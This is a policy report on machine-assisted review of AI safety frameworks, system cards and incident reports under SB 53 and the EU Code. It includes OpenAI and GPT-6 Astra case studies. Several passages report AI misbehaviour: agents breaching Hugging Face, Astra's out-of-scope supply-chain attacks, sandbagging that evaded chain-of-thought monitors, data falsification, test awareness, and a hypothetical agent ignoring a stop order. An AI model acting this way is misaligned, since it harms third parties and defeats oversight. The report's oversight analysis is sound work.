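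A developer can publish a justification on time and still leave a change unexplained. Williams and Freund found that Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its thresholds in version 3.0 without giving a reason. They suggest Anthropic may have decided these risks were unlikely to be catastrophic. In a document covered by SB 53, a gap like this would be worth writing to the company about, since the law doesn't specify how much detail a justification needs. A language model can find such gaps by searching the published reasons for an explanation of each removed or weakened commitment.

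The EU Code of Practice covers more changes but requires less public disclosure. Signatories must include a changelog with every update, material or not, giving the version number, the date, and how and why the framework changed. They must give the AI Office the updated text within five business days of confirming it, so the office can check the changelog against its own comparison of the two versions. They must also reassess the framework at least every twelve months, and sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate or that they are not following it. One such reason is a serious incident that suggests the risks from a model are no longer acceptable.

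### OpenAI's rewrite of its Preparedness Framework

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its main safety framework, the Preparedness Framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, gave two reasons why stronger safeguards had become urgent. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a model it was about to release, might reach the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

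*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, Axios, 2026) reports that most of OpenAI's safety framework dates from December 2023, when many of the dangers it covers were theoretical. But OpenAI had already revised the framework in April 2025, as Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported. That revision dropped persuasion. Anyone with both versions could measure how much of the 2023 text survived. Word overlap suits that question because it is about wording, not what the company promises.

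Constantin reports that the announcement included a new rule requiring software to monitor a model's internal signals during all reinforcement learning on OpenAI's most capable models. The software is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and it adds about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do.

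The monitoring rule is specific and firm, but OpenAI announced it separately from the framework. A reviewer should log it with its four fields and check whether the rewritten framework includes it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a November post, adds more practices of this kind, such as a safety review before a model can move to the next stage of development. If rules like these appear only in blog posts, SB 53's duty to comply with the framework may not cover them.

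Until OpenAI publishes a new framework, the old text is the standard to check against. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published two weeks after the announcement, rated Astra "Critical" under the existing framework. On a plain reading of SB 53, the 30-day period starts when a company changes its framework, not when it announces plans to do so.

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework in response to the new laws, so California may hold OpenAI to that document rather than to the Preparedness Framework. But if the governance framework takes its thresholds or safeguards from the Preparedness Framework, rewriting the Preparedness Framework would also change OpenAI's legal commitments, and a program comparing versions of the governance framework would find no difference. The reviewer should therefore save every document that a framework refers to and compare new versions of those as well.

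## What text analysis of company filings found in securities regulation

Investors were comparing successive versions of company documents long before anyone tracked safety frameworks. US public companies must file annual reports (10-Ks) and quarterly reports (10-Qs) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. The SEC has published these reports in an online archive called EDGAR since 1994. In *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) counted about 361,000 machine downloads of 10-Ks and 10-Qs in 2003 and 165 million in 2016, when machines made 78% of all downloads.

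Text analysis of company filings is probably the longest-running test of machine reading of mandatory disclosures. Unlike in privacy research, researchers can check whether a feature of the text is associated with measurable events after the filing. These include share price movements, bankruptcies and restatements, in which a company corrects figures it published earlier.

### Words that mean something else in a filing

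Early studies measured a document's tone by counting negative words, often from a Harvard list compiled for psychology and sociology. Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, tested the list on 50,115 annual reports from 1994 to 2008. They found that 73.8% of the words it counted as negative aren't normally negative in finance, such as "tax", "cost", "liability", and "vice" (as in vice-president).

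Most of these words only add noise. "Mine" and "cancer" do more harm because they identify mining companies and drug makers. A researcher could therefore mistake a difference between industries for a difference in tone.

Loughran and McDonald compiled their own list of 2,337 negative words, including some that the Harvard list lacked, such as "felony" and "misstatement". They sorted companies into five groups by the share of negative words in their reports and compared share returns over the four days from filing. Returns followed a strong pattern across the groups when the new list was used, but no pattern with the Harvard list. Neither list helped predict later returns. Counting negative words only in the section where managers discuss the year's results worked no better than counting them in the whole report.

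They also tried giving each word a weight:

weight = (1 + log *tf*) ÷ (1 + log *a*) × log(*N* ÷ *df*)

Here *tf* is the number of times the word occurs in the document, *a* is the document's average word count, *N* is the number of documents, and *df* is the number that contain the word. "Loss" occurs in more than 90% of the reports, so its last factor is below 0.11, compared with about eight for a rare word like "aggravates". With these weights the two lists gave similar results, which suggests that a few very common words caused much of the problem with the Harvard list.

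Other general tools had the same problem. *The Use of Word Lists in Textual Analysis (Digest Summary)* (Larocco, 2015) summarises a later study of more than 77,000 annual reports, which concluded that the text-analysis program Diction was unsuitable for measuring their tone.

A general word list would work even worse on safety frameworks. Words like "attack", "weapon" and "catastrophic" describe the risks a framework covers, so the most thorough framework would get the most negative score. A language model takes context into account and should avoid the crudest of these mistakes. It could still read "critical" in its everyday sense when the company has defined "Critical" as a risk level, which is a good reason to supply the company's definitions with each question.

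Loughran and McDonald excluded exhibits from their word counts because the standard certificate that chief executives sign contains "untrue", "omit" and "fraud" regardless of the company's condition. Anyone comparing system cards should likewise exclude text that a company repeats in every card.

### What a change in wording predicts

*Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) examined changes between filings instead of tone. It used the complete history of American companies' quarterly and annual reports to separate "changers", which had altered the language and construction of their reports, from "nonchangers". A portfolio that bought the nonchangers and bet against the changers would have earned up to 1.88% a month, or over 22% a year, beyond what standard measures of risk would explain. Changes in the annual report (the 10-K) also predicted later earnings, profitability, news and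 bankruptcies.

Share prices did not react when the changed reports came out, which Cohen and colleagues take as a sign that investors weren't paying attention. Prices reflected the information only later, although the reports were public.

This is the best evidence that tracking versions is worthwhile, but it is weak evidence about any single edit because the returns come from many companies taken together. "Up to" refers to the most profitable version of the strategy. Cao and colleagues cite the same research for a fivefold increase in the length of 10-Ks between 2005 and 2017, and a more than twelvefold increase in the number of changes from one filing to the next. The signal may be weaker now that investors know about it, although Advisor Perspectives (2026) still cites the finding in a commentary for investors.

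For a safety framework, an unusually large change in wording is therefore a good reason to start comparing the commitments one by one.

### What the SEC built

The SEC began its own experiments shortly after the start of the financial crisis, using simple word counts. Staff searched filings for credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, to see if the mentions could have given early warning. Three banks were the first to mention them in a 10-K, in 1998, and more than 100 companies had done so by 2004. The big increase came only in 2009, when the crisis was well under way. Bauguess (2017), then the SEC's acting chief economist, added in the speech *The Role of Big Data, Machine Learning, and AI in Assessing Risks* that an earlier rise would have helped only if staff had already known to look for it.

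The staff then turned to topic modelling, in which software finds groups of words that tend to occur together, called topics, and estimates how much of each document belongs to each topic. Nobody has to choose the topics beforehand. SEC researchers found that companies facing enforcement action over their financial reporting had discussed performance less, which is consistent with playing down bad news.

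The SEC combined two programs to assess investment advisers. One flagged unusual filings based on their topics and a count of negative financial words. The other, trained on the results of past examinations, predicted which advisers carried the most risk. In tests on past data, the combined programs were five times better than random at identifying language that could merit a referral to the enforcement division.

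How good that result is depends on the share of filings that merit a referral, which Bauguess did not give. Suppose "five times better" means that a flagged filing is five times as likely as a random one to merit a referral. If one filing in 100 merits a referral, 95 of every 100 flags are false alarms, and if one in ten does, half are. Bauguess acknowledged that innocent conduct often explains a flag, and expected expert staff to examine each one critically.

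A tool whose flags are false alarms 95 times in 100 can still be useful to an agency that only has the staff to examine some advisers. It is much less useful for a handful of frontier developers, because people can read all their documents. The closer parallel in AI regulation is sorting through a large number of incident reports from the public.

The SEC also had a tool for companies' accounts, the Corporate Issuer Risk Assessment program, which showed staff more than 230 measures on a dashboard. Journalists nicknamed its predecessor "Robocop". Bauguess objected in a 2016 speech, *Has Big Data Made Us Lazy?*, that the nickname made it sound as if a machine took the important decisions. Staff used the tools to decide where to look and, when they received a complaint about a company, to see at once whether its figures were consistent with the allegation.

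A securities fraud case needs evidence of material deception, a connection with the purchase or sale of securities, and intent. A high-risk label establishes none of these, and often doesn't identify a particular act. Bauguess argued that a program's prediction cannot and should not be the sole basis of an enforcement action, which still needs witnesses or documents.

Both speeches come from the office that built the tools, and the SEC may work differently now. But their reasoning applies to SB 53, under which the Attorney General would also have to prove a violation.

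### Companies that write for machines

Loughran and McDonald published their word list, so both companies and the trading firms that adopted it could read it. According to Quartz, many of the programs that banks and hedge funds built to read filings were trained on the list.

In a 2023 journal article, Cao and colleagues tested whether companies changed their wording in response to machine readers. They counted an IP address as a machine if it downloaded the filings of more than 50 companies in a day, and used the previous year's downloads to estimate how many machine readers each new filing would have. Half of the ten heaviest machine downloaders were prominent quantitative hedge funds, such as Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma. The main sample was 324,607 filings from 2004 to 2016.

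Companies with more machine readers filed reports that were easier for software to process, for instance with tables and numbers that a program could extract cleanly. A one-standard-deviation increase in machine readership was associated with a 0.18 to 0.24 standard deviation increase in machine readability. Downloads by other readers showed no such association.

The test of wording relied on when the new word list was published. The Harvard list had been available for years, while Loughran and McDonald's appeared in print in 2011. If companies were writing for machines, those with many machine readers should have started avoiding words on the new list after 2011, but not words on the old one.

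Cao and colleagues found that after 2011, a one-standard-deviation increase in machine readership was associated with about one fewer word from the new list per 1,000 words, compared with an average of about 16. Use of words from the Harvard list did not fall, and in one version of the test it rose slightly, perhaps because managers were swapping in synonyms. Until 2011, word use had moved in parallel at the companies with the most and the fewest machine readers.

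The effect is small, and the study is observational. Loughran and McDonald's paper had been circulating since 2009, so the start date is less precise than it seems. Still, it is hard to think of another reason for companies with many machine readers to start avoiding one list of negative words and not the other.

Loughran and McDonald had also published word lists for uncertainty, litigation, weak wording ("possibly", "could") and strong wording ("always", "must"). Cao and colleagues report that companies with many machine readers became more averse to those words as well. In 2018 Google released BERT, an early language model that takes account of word order and context. After that, companies whose shareholders had more AI expertise made larger cuts than other companies to the share of their sentences that a financial version of BERT rated negative.

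Managers also changed how they spoke on recorded calls with investors. Those whose companies had more machine readers scored as more positive and excited in voice-analysis software. Luke Ellis, chief executive of the investment firm Man Group, took coaching to avoid words that algorithms might pick up.

Cao and colleagues found that companies that needed outside financing adapted more, and those with a higher risk of lawsuits adapted less. So the changes seem to depend on what a company gains from a better score and what it could lose by misleading people.

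This probably affected the SEC's own analysis too. The tone measure in its adviser program counted negative financial words, and Bauguess cited Loughran and McDonald's paper for it in 2017. By then, the companies whose filings had the most machine readers had been avoiding those words for about six years. Investment advisers file different forms, and nobody seems to have tested whether they adapted, but the word list was public, so they could see it too.

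### What developers might do, and how a regulator can respond

A frontier developer is much better placed to adapt than those companies were. It can run a draft framework through the same model the regulator uses, or one as good, and revise the text until the model marks every item on the checklist "yes". The checklist is easy to reconstruct because the law is public.

Some of this would be welcome, such as clear headings and thresholds written out in text instead of charts. Cao and colleagues also consider easier formatting harmless or helpful, but they worry about wording. If a developer knows that a reviewer ranks "will" above "may", it can write "will" throughout and move the hedge into a condition, as in "we will pause if we judge that the risk requires it". A program that scored only the verbs would wrongly rate the framework as stronger.

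The finding about lawsuits suggests that penalties restrain this, but SB 53's maximum penalty is very small compared with a large developer's revenue. Fear of embarrassment may restrain developers more, since journalists and rivals also read the published frameworks.

A regulator's best response is to make supplying the information the easiest way to pass. The list of elements should stay public and fixed, so that companies know what the law requires and reviewers can compare one year with the next. The follow-up questions can change from one review to the next. On outside testing, one review might ask which organisation did the work, and the next might ask what access it had or whether it finished before the release. A vague sentence about "external experts" would answer none of these. A framework written to answer every possible follow-up would be informative. SB 53 doesn't require all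 this detail, so an unanswered follow-up justifies a letter to the company but not a finding of breach.

Companies have less room to choose their words when they fill in structured fields. Between 2009 and 2011, the SEC phased in a requirement that companies file financial statements in a tagged format that software can read directly. A form for frontier models could have separate fields for the release date, each threshold, the test used, the result and the name of any outside evaluator. The EU's Model Documentation Form already works partly this way, and Illinois will require machine-readable risk summaries. California would need companies' cooperation or a change in the law to adopt such a form.

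Correctly formatted data can still be false. In an interview in Behavox Radar's *The Trouble With Machines*, Bauguess said that "no amount of data format validation can fix a reporting error" and gave the example of a valid date that doesn't match the event it is supposed to record.

People should also read a random sample of the answers that the model passed, because a developer that writes to satisfy the model will produce "yes" answers that look convincing, not suspicious. If 12 of the model's 120 "yes" answers across six frameworks rest on empty sentences, a random sample of 20 has about a 90% chance of including at least one of those 12. The sample has to be random because a developer could learn to avoid any features that trigger human review.

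### Few outcomes to test against

Loughran and McDonald could show that their word list worked better than Harvard's because they had share returns for thousands of companies. *Lazy Prices* used data on returns, earnings and bankruptcies. The SEC had the results of past examinations, although Bauguess pointed out that a program trained on past cases learns only what detected fraud looks like.

AI safety has very little of this. California's reporting requirements took effect in January 2026, and only a few developers are large enough to be required to have a framework. The catastrophes the frameworks are meant to prevent haven't happened, so they can't yet be used to compare vague frameworks with precise ones.

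Incident reports will help show whether vague safety frameworks predict serious incidents, but slowly. If a regulator ranks ten frameworks by vagueness and two of the ten developers later report serious incidents, there is only a 1 in 45 chance that those two would happen to have the vaguest frameworks. Such a result would look like good evidence that vagueness predicts incidents, but one more incident at a company with a precise framework would weaken it considerably. A developer might also report more incidents because it looks harder for them, which would make the most careful company appear the most dangerous.

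Until there are more outcomes, a reviewer can use a change in wording or a vague threshold to decide which page to read and what to ask the company, but not to claim that one developer is riskier than another. A regulator that wants to test such claims later should save the model's answers now, with the date and the exact question, before anyone knows which developers will have incidents.

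## Cross-checking model cards against frameworks, release dates and outside evidence

AI regulators have few outcomes to test a safety framework against, but they can check documents against each other. Many of a system card's claims about dates, test results and safeguards have a second source, such as the framework, a release announcement or an outside evaluator's report. A card can contain every element on the checklist and still conflict with one of these sources.

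### One timeline per model

A language model first extracts the claims from each document. A claim here is a single statement about a model that could turn out to be false. The record for each claim includes the quotation, the page, the exact model version, the date of the event, and the date the company published the claim. For test results, the record also includes the number of runs, what counted as a success, and whether the company's safeguards were on.

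An ordinary program then sorts the claims by date. The timeline below is for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which has a change log, and from OpenAI's earlier announcement about the model. Others come from the list of posts from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. The rest come from two news reports, Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026) and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

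| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI publishes its Frontier Governance Framework |
| 1 September | OpenAI announces that Astra meets its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra and publishes the system card |
| 9 September | OpenAI revises the card's account of its alignment tests, which check whether the model acts as intended |
| 14 September | *Fortune* reports a watchdog's allegation that the release broke SB 53 |
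| 22 September | OpenAI corrects Astra's scores on a health test and adds an appendix on two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| 28 September | AISI publishes its test of simulated attacks by Astra |
| 29 September | OpenAI adds an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra |
| 1 December | AISI announces that Astra took over a simulated company network in every completed run |

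The Astra card changed on three dates in its first month, so it exists in four versions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a separate page dated 3 September, makes the same seven points as the card's opening summary, almost word for word. The card now also has a sentence on the limits of the alignment tests that the overview lacks. OpenAI probably added it on 9 September, when, according to the change log, the card gained more detail on those limits. Without the change log, a reviewer comparing the two pages might suspect that OpenAI had given two audiences different accounts on the same day.

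News reports need the same care. Forlini's article of 14 September refers to "last week's debut" of Astra, which a program would place between 7 and 13 September, but the article links to a 3 September *Fortune* story about the launch.

### Pairing and labelling the claims

The language model then looks for a claim from another source to compare with each claim. A card with 300 claims and a framework with 40 make 12,000 possible pairs, so the language model should sort both sets by subject and compare only claims on the same subject. The reviewer can start with the claims that matter most legally, such as ratings against thresholds, release dates and the safeguards the framework requires.

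The second source has to be independent of the first. The *Safety overview* can't confirm the card, because the same company published the same text in both. Ten news stories about one AISI result all repeat the same evidence, so the reviewer should go to AISI's own report.

| Label | When to use it | Example for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Both sources support the same fact | OpenAI rates Astra able to attack well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance, and AISI's December test on a simulated network points the same way |
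| Contradictory | Both sources are about the same thing and can't both be right | *Fortune* reported that no section of the card corresponds to any of the governance framework's four risk categories, but the card has sections on cybersecurity and on biological and chemical risks |
| Unmatched | One source has the claim and the other has nothing on it | The governance framework defines tiers for loss of control, and OpenAI's ratings for Astra don't include one |
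| Not comparable | The sources measure different things, or a detail needed to compare them is missing | The card gives 60 of 499 runs for simulated attacks, and AISI's later figure is 29.2% |

The reviewer should run the same second search that the checklist procedure uses for a "no" before accepting "unmatched". A person should read every pair labelled "contradictory", since that label is the most likely to lead to a letter to the company.

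### Whether the report came in time

SB 53 requires developers to publish the transparency report by the time they release the model, so a reviewer can check the timing by comparing two dates. Astra's card has the same date as its release, so it was on time, though the reviewer's saved copies are better evidence of when a card was published than the date printed on it.

Developers often missed this standard before it became law. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users in late March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published its model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a card about six weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

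None of these releases broke SB 53, which wasn't yet in force, but they are useful trial cases for a timing check. The "experimental" label probably wouldn't help Google now, because its release was open to ordinary users as well as outside testers. For Grok 4, the two dates would be enough if the model was above the compute threshold. For GPT-4.1, the answer would be "unknown" until someone established how much computation OpenAI had used to train it.

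Appendices complicate the check because they can be published later than the date on the card. OpenAI's information on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna appeared on 22 September in a card dated 3 September. A program that used the card's date would wrongly record that both models had a report by 3 September. The review therefore needs a separate date for each appendix and a separate timeline for each model.

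It is harder to decide whether the "dots" agents needed a new report. OpenAI describes them as built on existing model capabilities, which suggests it doesn't regard them as a "substantially modified" model. SB 53 leaves that test to each developer's framework. The closest passage in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers when OpenAI will update a Model Report for the EU, for example after further training materially changes a model's capabilities. It doesn't use California's phrase or give a separate test for California, so a reviewer should record that element as "partly" and ask OpenAI which test it applied.

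### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project, the watchdog group behind the Watchtower tracker, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. It based the allegation on a comparison of OpenAI's governance framework with its system cards. The framework defines risk tiers one to three, but Forlini reports that OpenAI assigned no tier to GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, argued that SB 53 lets companies choose their own rules but requires them to follow those rules.

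OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shared its findings through system cards and frameworks. It called its older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the governance framework explained how its practices fit specific legal requirements. It had described the relationship between the two frameworks in much the same way when it published the governance framework in May. OpenAI did not claim in its reply that the cards contain tiers.

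The framework's text partly supports each side. *Fortune* describes it as a commitment to give each new model a tier in all four risk categories, with different safeguards for each tier. OpenAI's wording is looser. In the framework, OpenAI estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", defines no tiers for harmful manipulation, and doesn't list safeguards for each tier. It promises to publish "details of these assessments" in system cards or elsewhere, but doesn't promise to publish the tier.

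But OpenAI also writes, without that qualification, that it reviews each category's tiers when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. By that wording, someone at OpenAI should have considered Astra's tiers before 3 September, and there should be a record of it.

The card's own conclusions, like the *Safety overview*, use only the Preparedness Framework's levels. The table sets them beside the tiers.

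| Risk category | Tiers in the governance framework | OpenAI's rating in the Astra card | Tier a reader could infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | 1 to 3 | "Critical" | Probably 3 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 1 to 3 | "High" for biological and chemical | Probably 2 |
| Harmful manipulation | None defined | None | None exists |
| Loss of control | 1 to 3, mostly "exploratory" | Below "High" for AI self-improvement, with no overall rating | Unclear |

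The definitions make two of the tiers fairly easy to guess. OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" because, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The framework describes cyber Tier 3 in nearly the same terms. Tier 2 for biological and chemical risk has nearly the same definition as "High". For these categories, OpenAI seems to have done the assessment without stating the tier.

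Midas has a stronger point on loss of control, which it says the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess. Tier 2 for that risk describes a model that can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The card has plenty of evidence on this. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate sabotage test, a monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught almost every attempt. The card doesn't give OpenAI's judgement on whether these results amount to "reliably" evading detection. OpenAI's best defence is that these tiers are exploratory under its framework, apart from the part on self-improvement, which the card does rate.

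The legal question is whether the "results" that SB 53 requires a transparency report to summarise include the tier itself. Midas can argue that when a framework works by tiers, the tier is the result. OpenAI can argue that pages of test scores are more informative to the public than a tier number. That argument seems reasonable for cybersecurity but weak for loss of control, where the reader gets the scores but no conclusion. Without settling this question, a regulator could still make progress by asking OpenAI which tiers it assigned to the three models, when it assigned them, and where it recorded them. The EU's AI Office may already have some of this information, since under its framework OpenAI puts the results of these assessments in its Model Reports.

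A plain text search for "Tier" would have been enough to raise the original question. A language model would then help match "Critical" to Tier 3 by definition instead of by name, and find qualifiers such as "where appropriate and practicable" that a news summary leaves out. A lawyer would need to interpret "results" in the statute.

### The dispute over "in conjunction with"

Midas had made a similar accusation seven months earlier. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in early February 2026, was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards to stop models with high cyber risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. Midas alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these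 safeguards.

OpenAI answered that the model didn't need the safeguards. It wrote in the system card that they are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the card was meant to clarify it.

The four fields for comparing commitments show how narrow the disagreement is.

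| Field | Midas's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Who | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| What | Safeguards against a misaligned model | The same |
| When | The model is "High" for cybersecurity | The model is "High" for cybersecurity and has long-range autonomy |
| How firmly | Required | Required |

A language model could have flagged the problem on release day, before any journalist called, by comparing the model card with the framework. The card gives the rating that, on Midas's reading, triggers the safeguards, and then explains why OpenAI did not apply them. It also contains a condition that Midas and its supporters say is not in the framework, a clarification OpenAI published only when it released the model.

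The label would still have been "contradictory, subject to interpretation", and more searching would not have resolved the dispute, because OpenAI and its critics were reading the same passage. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that it "doesn't look ambiguous to me". A court would have to decide whether the passage was ambiguous, whether the company's intention counts if it was, and whether a system card can clarify a framework or only a revision can. If the card in effect changed the framework, SB 53's 30-day rule for publishing changes might also apply. A language model asked to choose between the readings would produce a fluent argument for one of them, and the regulator shouldn't give that argument any weight.

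OpenAI's reading also depends on the factual claim that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The company based this on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. Midas replied that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. These two claims are "not comparable" unless the benchmarks measure what OpenAI means by long-range autonomy, which a subject expert would have to check.

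A reviewer can't use OpenAI's governance framework as the standard for a release in February, because OpenAI published it in May. In the framework, OpenAI writes that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. The same caution, applied to autonomy, would have favoured Midas.

OpenAI's critics have the better argument on timing, because a company that knows its safety rule is ambiguous can rewrite the rule before releasing the first model it might cover. Whether failing to do so broke the law is a separate question, and California's Attorney General declined at the time to confirm or deny any investigation.

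### Comparing a card with outside evaluations

Privacy researchers have compared apps' privacy policies with the apps' network traffic. Outside evaluations are the closest equivalent AI regulators have to that traffic, but they are easy to misread because evaluators rarely run the same test twice under the same conditions.

AISI tested whether Astra would attack targets outside the permitted scope of a simulated cybersecurity exercise that involved no real systems. OpenAI included AISI's early findings in the system card. AISI's later report, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), plots the share of runs that reached each stage of a supply-chain attack, which targets software that other people's systems depend on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the shares for completed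 attacks.

| | System card | AISI's later report |
|---|---|---|
| Astra | 60 of 499 runs (12.0%) | 29.2% of runs |
| What the figure counts | "This behavior", which follows a description of malicious actions including supply-chain attacks | Completed supply-chain attacks |
| Astra, with a stricter statement of scope | 2 of 500 runs (0.4%) | Completed attacks still occurred occasionally |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No figure | 6.3% |
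| GPT-5.5 | No figure | None, from a smaller set of runs |

These figures can't describe the same runs counted in the same way. If the card's 12.0% covers all malicious actions, completed attacks can't have a higher rate on the same runs, because they are only some of those actions. If both figures count completed attacks, the gap is far too large to be chance, unless the later set of runs was very small. With 499 runs, random variation would normally move a 12% rate by about three percentage points either way.

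The card contains evidence for two possible explanations. The later report may cover a different selection of runs, since the card mentions follow-up experiments that AISI was still running and a subset of runs that were more likely to produce the behaviour. AISI also classified the attack stages by hand after the runs, which may have changed what counted. Neither explanation is confirmed, so the correct label is "not comparable". To change that label, a reviewer would need the number of runs behind the 29.2% and the rule for counting each one.

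It would therefore be wrong to write that OpenAI understated the attack rate by more than half. A language model could also make the opposite mistake and match two figures that measure different things. The card gives 27% for how often Astra went ahead after asking permission and receiving only automated replies, and a program looking for the number closest to 29.2% would choose that one.

A headline claim in OpenAI's model card is that Astra is stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI supports this with 54,218 simulated coding tasks from its own staff's work, in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. In AISI's test, Astra completed attacks more than four times as often as Sol. Both results can be true, because the pressures to misbehave differ between ordinary coding and a nearly impossible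 hacking exercise. But the general claim doesn't hold in AISI's setting, and readers can't learn this from the card's summary of the test, which gives no figure for Sol.

A regulator should ask whether OpenAI had AISI's figure for Sol on 3 September. If it did, leaving the figure out of the model card matters under SB 53's ban on misleading statements, although the exception for reasonable, good-faith statements might apply. If AISI produced the figure later, the card was fair when OpenAI published it. The change log records no update on this point up to 29 September, the day after AISI's post.

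Evaluators can also seem to disagree because they use the same word differently. The security company Irregular, which tested Astra for the card, saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets. OpenAI's own experts report in the same card that Astra broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In December, Help Net Security reported that Astra had solved AISI's "hardened" simulated network in every completed run. But AISI's network had no human defenders, a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, and the models' safeguards were off. The record should define "hardened" separately for each claim before anyone compares the claims.

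The December result also involved a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which took a median of 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. A reviewer who dropped the ".2" would match the newer model's figure to the older model's system card.

Finally, the reviewer should record the evaluator's own caveats beside each result. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo had three days with a near-final version of Astra, which often wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under those conditions weren't substantial evidence either way. A language model that extracted only the numbers would label them "consistent" with OpenAI's claim of better alignment, which gives them more weight than Apollo does.

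## Sorting and linking incident reports

Unlike an outside evaluation, which shows how a model behaves in a test, an incident report describes something that has already gone wrong, and it often arrives before anyone knows all the facts. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) count triage, the sorting of incoming reports by urgency, among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Triage depends on legal definitions that are narrower than they sound.

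### What a developer has to report

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report any "critical safety incident" involving its frontier models, which means one of these events:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changing or stealing them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises, using SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
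- a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, unless it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour

The theft of a model's weights would therefore not have to be reported if it hurt no one. Deception is the only event on the list that must be reported even without actual harm.

Broader versions of this definition are easy to pick up by mistake. One is in SB 53's whistleblower protections, where stealing weights counts even if it only damages property. That version helps determine which employees the law protects and doesn't affect what a company must report. A press release on the California State Senate website gives "major cyber-attacks" and "loss of model control" as examples of reportable incidents, without mentioning injury. Software that used either version would wrongly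 flag companies for failing to report events that the law doesn't cover.

In Europe, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice sets the deadline according to the harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
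| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The time allowed for reporting starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. A near miss doesn't need its own report, but the company must include data on near misses that seem connected to an incident it does report.

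The five-day category is the least certain legally. In its summary of draft EU guidance on high-risk AI systems, Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that a malfunction counts as a serious incident under the AI Act only if it leads to one of four outcomes, which are the harms in the other three rows of the table. The Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over its own, so a company could argue that a break-in that damaged nothing isn't a serious incident. Freshfields lists deadlines of two, ten and 15 days for high-risk systems, with no separate one for cyberattacks.

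The European Commission (2025) notes in its draft guidance that the EU AI Act doesn't define "incident", and DLA Piper (2025) reports that the guidance generally treats it as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs. An agent that escapes from a test environment fits that description better than a model that performs normally while a criminal uses it.

### One incident on two calendars

Suppose a hospital in Dublin uses an agent, built on a developer's released model, to manage its computers. The agent ignores an instruction to stop, breaks into a supplier's network and corrupts medication records. Two patients fall seriously ill after receiving the wrong doses. On Monday 1 March 2027 the developer learns that its model was responsible. The table counts 2 March as day one.

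| Date in 2027 | California | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Tell an appropriate authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | |
| 3 March | | Initial report, if the hospital's services suffered serious and irreversible disruption |
| 6 March | | Initial report, because of the break-in |
| 11 March | | Initial report, if a patient's death were the only trigger |
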